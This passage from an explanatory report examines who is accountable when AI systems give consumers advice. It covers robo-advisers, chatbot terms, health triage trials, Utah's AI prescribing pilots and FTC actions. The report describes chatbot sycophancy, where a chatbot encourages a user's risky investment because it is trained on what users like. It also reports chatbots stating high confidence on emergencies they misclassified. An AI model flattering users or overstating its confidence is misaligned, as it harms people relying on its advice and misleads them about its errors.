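| Dedicated health or finance feature | Asking ChatGPT Health whether to go to hospital | Usually the same, plus device rules if the feature counts as a medical device | The same, and the FDA for devices |
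| Robo-adviser | Having software choose and manage investments | Loyalty and care | The firm, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state regulator |
| Agent that pays or trades | Having software book a flight or sell shares | Payment and securities rules that lawmakers wrote for people | The bank or broker, if the rules cover the mistake |
| Decision-making app | Working through whether to take a job | Very little beyond its terms | Often only the app's maker |

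### Loyalty, care and disclaimers

A robo-adviser is an investment adviser that relies mostly on software. The client answers questions about age, savings and how they would react to a loss. The software turns the answers into a risk score, which determines how much of the client's money goes into shares and how much into bonds.

In the US, the firm behind the software usually has to register as an investment adviser, and it then owes its clients the same duties as a human adviser. Its duty of care requires it to give advice that is in the client's best interest and based on a reasonable understanding of their circumstances. Its duty of loyalty forbids it to put its own interests first and requires it to disclose conflicts of interest. The firm and the client can agree on what the service covers, but the SEC does not let the client waive these duties altogether.

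In 2022, three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients to settle SEC charges over Schwab's robo-adviser. The SEC alleged that the robo-adviser held part of each client's money in cash, from which Schwab earned income, and that Schwab had not told clients the cash would reduce their returns in most market conditions. The subsidiaries did not admit or deny the allegations. Clients can also sue under the federal law on advisers, but a 1979 Supreme Court decision limits them to cancelling the contract and recovering fees. To claim investment losses, they must use state law.

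Chatbot companies try to avoid such duties in their terms. OpenAI's December 2024 terms, which applied outside most of Europe, said users should not treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. They also limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. If a court enforced that limit, someone paying $20 a month who lost $20,000 on a bad suggestion could recover at most $240.

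It is unclear whether a chatbot company can count as an investment adviser. The law covers firms in the business of giving advice about securities for pay, and the Supreme Court has excluded publishers whose advice is impersonal. A chatbot's answer about a user's own savings is personal, but the company can argue that it sells a general tool. *AI in Consumer Finance*, a study by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, lists how these standards apply to AI advisers as an open question.

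A company can be held liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the airline was selling the passenger a ticket, so it had an ordinary duty to describe its fares accurately. This reasoning may not extend to makers of general chatbots, who are usually not selling the products their chatbots describe.

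Existing payment protections may not cover mistakes by AI agents that spend money for consumers. US rules limit a bank customer's losses from unauthorised electronic payments, often to $50 if the customer reports a lost card promptly. However, a payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it permission to use the account and has not told the bank that this permission has ended. If regulators treat an AI agent like a person with such permission, a customer whose agent books the wrong $900 flight may have no claim against the bank. Consumer Reports considers it unsettled who should be liable for an agent's mistakes and how explicitly users should have to approve its actions.

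### What consumers think of AI in finance

In late 2025 Consumer Reports surveyed 4,073 US adults about AI in financial services. Three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned about bias or unfair treatment. When asked whether current laws protected them adequately, 8% thought they did and 57% thought they did not. Most (92%) wanted companies to disclose when AI is involved in a financial decision, and 77% wanted the right to opt out of AI in major ones.

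According to *New Report*, Consumer Reports' announcement of the study, more people reported negative experiences with AI than positive ones, except in fraud detection, where customers benefit directly when the software stops a thief. A survey cannot show how often the other uses caused harm, and people who never learn why they were refused a loan cannot report whether AI was the reason.

Consumer Reports also warns about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. A chatbot may encourage someone who asks whether to put their savings into one company's shares, because developers train chatbots partly on what users like. Consumer Reports found no rules that specifically address sycophancy. An adviser with a duty of care would have to consider whether the client could afford the loss, even if the client did not want to hear about it.

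### Models that know more than their users can get from them

The best evidence on health advice comes from a trial led by the University of Oxford, which Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations, from a set of ten that doctors had written, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

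When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), later revised to cover the trial, notes that participants with a model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying conditions.

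Participants often left out important symptoms in their conversations with the models, and they didn't always recognise the relevant condition when a model suggested it. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was advised to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The models in the trial are now old, but more medical knowledge might not have helped much, since they already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when working without participants. A newer model might do better by asking about symptoms the user has not mentioned, but developers could find out only by testing it with people. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, and the results did not predict how real people would do.

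A more structured conversation may help when the user is already planning to see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either a basic chatbot or one of two versions of an agent that guided them through preparing for an appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about as safe. Participants gave their answers immediately after the conversation, so the study does not show whether their appointments went better.

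The advice patients get before an appointment can influence their treatment. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with mostly rural patients, raises the possibility that chatbots trained to be cautious about medicines will send patients to their doctors wanting tests instead, though the doctors can still disagree.

### Disputed tests of chatbot triage

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, had about 40 million daily users within weeks, by the company's count. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent test of the service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. To test its triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), they wrote 60 scenarios and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance. They compared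 the 960 answers with the urgency levels three doctors had chosen.

An AI health tool for the general public recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies it assessed and too much in 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. In one asthma case, the tool mentioned early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. It directed users to a suicide crisis line more reliably in lower-risk cases than when they described a specific plan.

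The 52% figure comes from only four scenarios, two about asthma attacks and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The tool chose too low a level in 33 of the 64 versions of these scenarios. The test also required it to answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

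Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the standard versions of those four scenarios to six other models in different formats:

| Format | Share of answers with too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answered in the model's own words | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answered with a letter | 21% |

In the second format, every answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care. The scoring scale had no same-day level, so these answers were scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of the models' free-text answers also told the patient to check something and seek more urgent care depending on the result, and a test limited to one message cannot capture what happens next. The 52% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. However,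 Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and an appointment later in the day may be too late for someone having a severe asthma attack.

Users also cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots how confident they were. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings available, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots classed as less urgent. A hospital might discover this problem by comparing the ratings with outcomes, as it could with a decision model's probabilities, but a person using a chatbot at home sees only one answer and cannot make that comparison.

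### Decision tools that cannot be marked right or wrong

Some apps help with choices that have no correct answer to check against, such as whether to move to another city. The *Decision-Making Calculator* from Teachers College, Columbia University, has users discuss a choice with an AI, rate their reasons for and against it, and consider counterarguments. It then scores their reasoning out of 100. The college does not guarantee accuracy or good outcomes, and advises people with serious health problems to seek professional help. The college also reports that users' average satisfaction rose after they completed the calculator.

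A rise in satisfaction straight after using a tool may not last. In *Decision Advisor*, Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle (2024) tested a non-AI tool made by their own organisation, Clearer Thinking. Users listed their options, learned about biases that might affect them, and estimated the probability and value of each option's consequences. The tool then calculated which option had the highest expected value. The researchers randomly assigned people facing a real decision either to use the tool or simply to state their options and preferred choice.

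When the outcome was known, up to six months later, participants rated their satisfaction and regret. The researchers subtracted regret from satisfaction to get a decision score:

| | Used the tool | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.04 | 3.22 |
| Regret | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| Decision score | 2.00 | 2.38 |

The difference in decision scores was statistically significant and came mainly from regret. The difference in satisfaction alone could easily be due to chance. Yet while people used the tool, their average confidence that they had chosen the best option rose from 70% to 77%. Afterwards, they were also more likely to feel that they had postponed the decision for too long.

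This result is only suggestive. Of 917 eligible people, 381 reached a decision and only 194 answered the follow-up survey. Among those who reached a decision, 56% of tool users answered the survey, compared with 46% of the others, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The score also measures how people felt, and people can regret a good decision. But Clearer Thinking had reason to hope for the opposite result, and if it had stopped after measuring the rise in confidence, it would have concluded that the tool worked. A company that sells a similar AI-based app should follow its users for at least as long before it claims to improve their decisions.

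### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah has let several companies offer services that do more than advise. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing agency to relax a state rule for one product for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The first prescribing pilot, run by the company Doctronic, began serving patients in January 2026. A patient confirms their identity, answers a chatbot's questions and pays $4. The software checks a national pharmacy database for the existing prescription and either renews it or passes the patient to a doctor.

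In October 2026, Nolla Health's pilot extended this to first prescriptions, for mild acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The software uses facial photographs and the patient's answers, and can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

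The pilots reduce physicians' involvement in stages:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | Renewals of about 190 medicines | Renewals of psychiatric medicines | First prescriptions and refills for mild acne |
| Physician approves each one first | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 250 | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | A further stage of 500 patients, with daily reviews |
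| Later checks | A random sample of about 10% | A monthly random sample | A weekly sample |

Legion must agree with its physicians more than 98% of the time in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. These checks are good at catching common mistakes but less good at catching rare ones. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. But a dangerous mistake that happens once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not occurring in the first 250 and a 29% chance of not occurring in the first 1,250.

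Most results so far measure agreement with clinicians. At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that early data released by the state showed 91% agreement, rising to 97% after a second review. If the second review covered only the disagreements, it could only have raised the figure. Yesil adds that agreement measures whether the system followed the protocol, not whether patients avoided harm. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations.

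The AI has also handled a smaller share of requests than the launch suggested. From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. This may be partly because the system is supposed to hand difficult cases to a doctor. With so few requests completed by the AI, there is still little evidence about what happens when no doctor is involved.

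After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). At that point, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

### Who answers for an AI prescription

Patients in the Utah pilots have much more protection than people who ask a chatbot for medical advice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, even when the AI issues it. Patients keep their usual rights to sue, including for malpractice. Companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms, and they must either buy insurance that covers the AI's errors or set aside their own funds.

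The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients, before its chatbot discusses a renewal, that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. The company must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The state can end the pilot at any time.

The named physician could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's errors, since thousands of prescriptions may carry the name of a physician who never saw those prescriptions. But this physician has more control than the loan officers who had to explain refusals, because physicians set the protocol that the system follows. Each company must also give pharmacists a direct line to a professional who can answer questions, and an injured patient can also bring a claim against the company.

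Doctors' main objection is that renewing a prescription gives a physician a chance to notice when the medicine no longer suits the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the head of the board and his colleagues had learned about the pilot from the news.

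Utah did not suspend Doctronic's program, but made several changes. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office. Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before leaving the first stage, rather than 250 in total. The state also removed two drugs from the approved list. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of refills, which partly addresses the board's concern.

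Utah cannot waive federal law, so its agreement with a company will not protect that company if the FDA or a court later decides that the pilot needed approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

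### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

For most chatbots, the nearest US equivalent to Utah's oversight is the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's. The company paid $193,000.

The agency has also questioned the makers of general chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for and limit harm to children and teenagers, and how they use personal information from conversations. The agency issued the orders under its power to conduct studies and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

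This is accountability in Bovens's sense, because the agency can compel answers and seek penalties. But the agency does not settle individual disputes, and consumers cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act themselves. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also removed the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers. Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice can report it and perhaps help build a case, but will probably have to seek compensation elsewhere.

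### Better than no advice

Direct services are most valuable to people who can't get a professional's help. Robo-advisers often charge about 0.25% of a client's savings a year, or $25 on $10,000, and many human advisers won't accept an account that small. A Utah patient who lives far from a doctor can use a direct service to renew a blood pressure prescription instead of running out of medication.

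The potential benefit is larger in places with few clinicians. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes chatbots in Ghana that collect symptoms by phone and recommend what to do. Some users may rely mainly on the recommendation to decide whether to see anyone. In Tanzania, software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, sometimes without a trained reader on site. An early test there found an AUC of 0.84 for distinguishing people with tuberculosis from those without it, which is useful if the alternative is no screening.

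Brown and Yamoah object that patients often don't know that software is assessing them or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask a person to check the result. They want services to disclose the AI's role, explain its limits in terms patients can understand, and always let patients reach a person. The last requirement is hard to meet where clinics use the software because clinicians are scarce. A clinic could offer human review only to people whose symptoms continue after a reassuring result, which would still catch some of the cases the software missed.

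In the Oxford-led trial, the control group also had no doctor, and did at least as well with search engines and their own knowledge as others did with a chatbot. A service therefore has to show that its users make better decisions than they would without it. If it does, the lack of a route for complaints is a reason to add one, and Utah's pilots suggest that this need not make the service expensive. Doctronic has to buy insurance or set aside its own funds, report complaints and accept liability, and it charges $4. The maker of a general chatbot has none of those specific obligations when a user asks whether it is safe to stop taking the same medicine.
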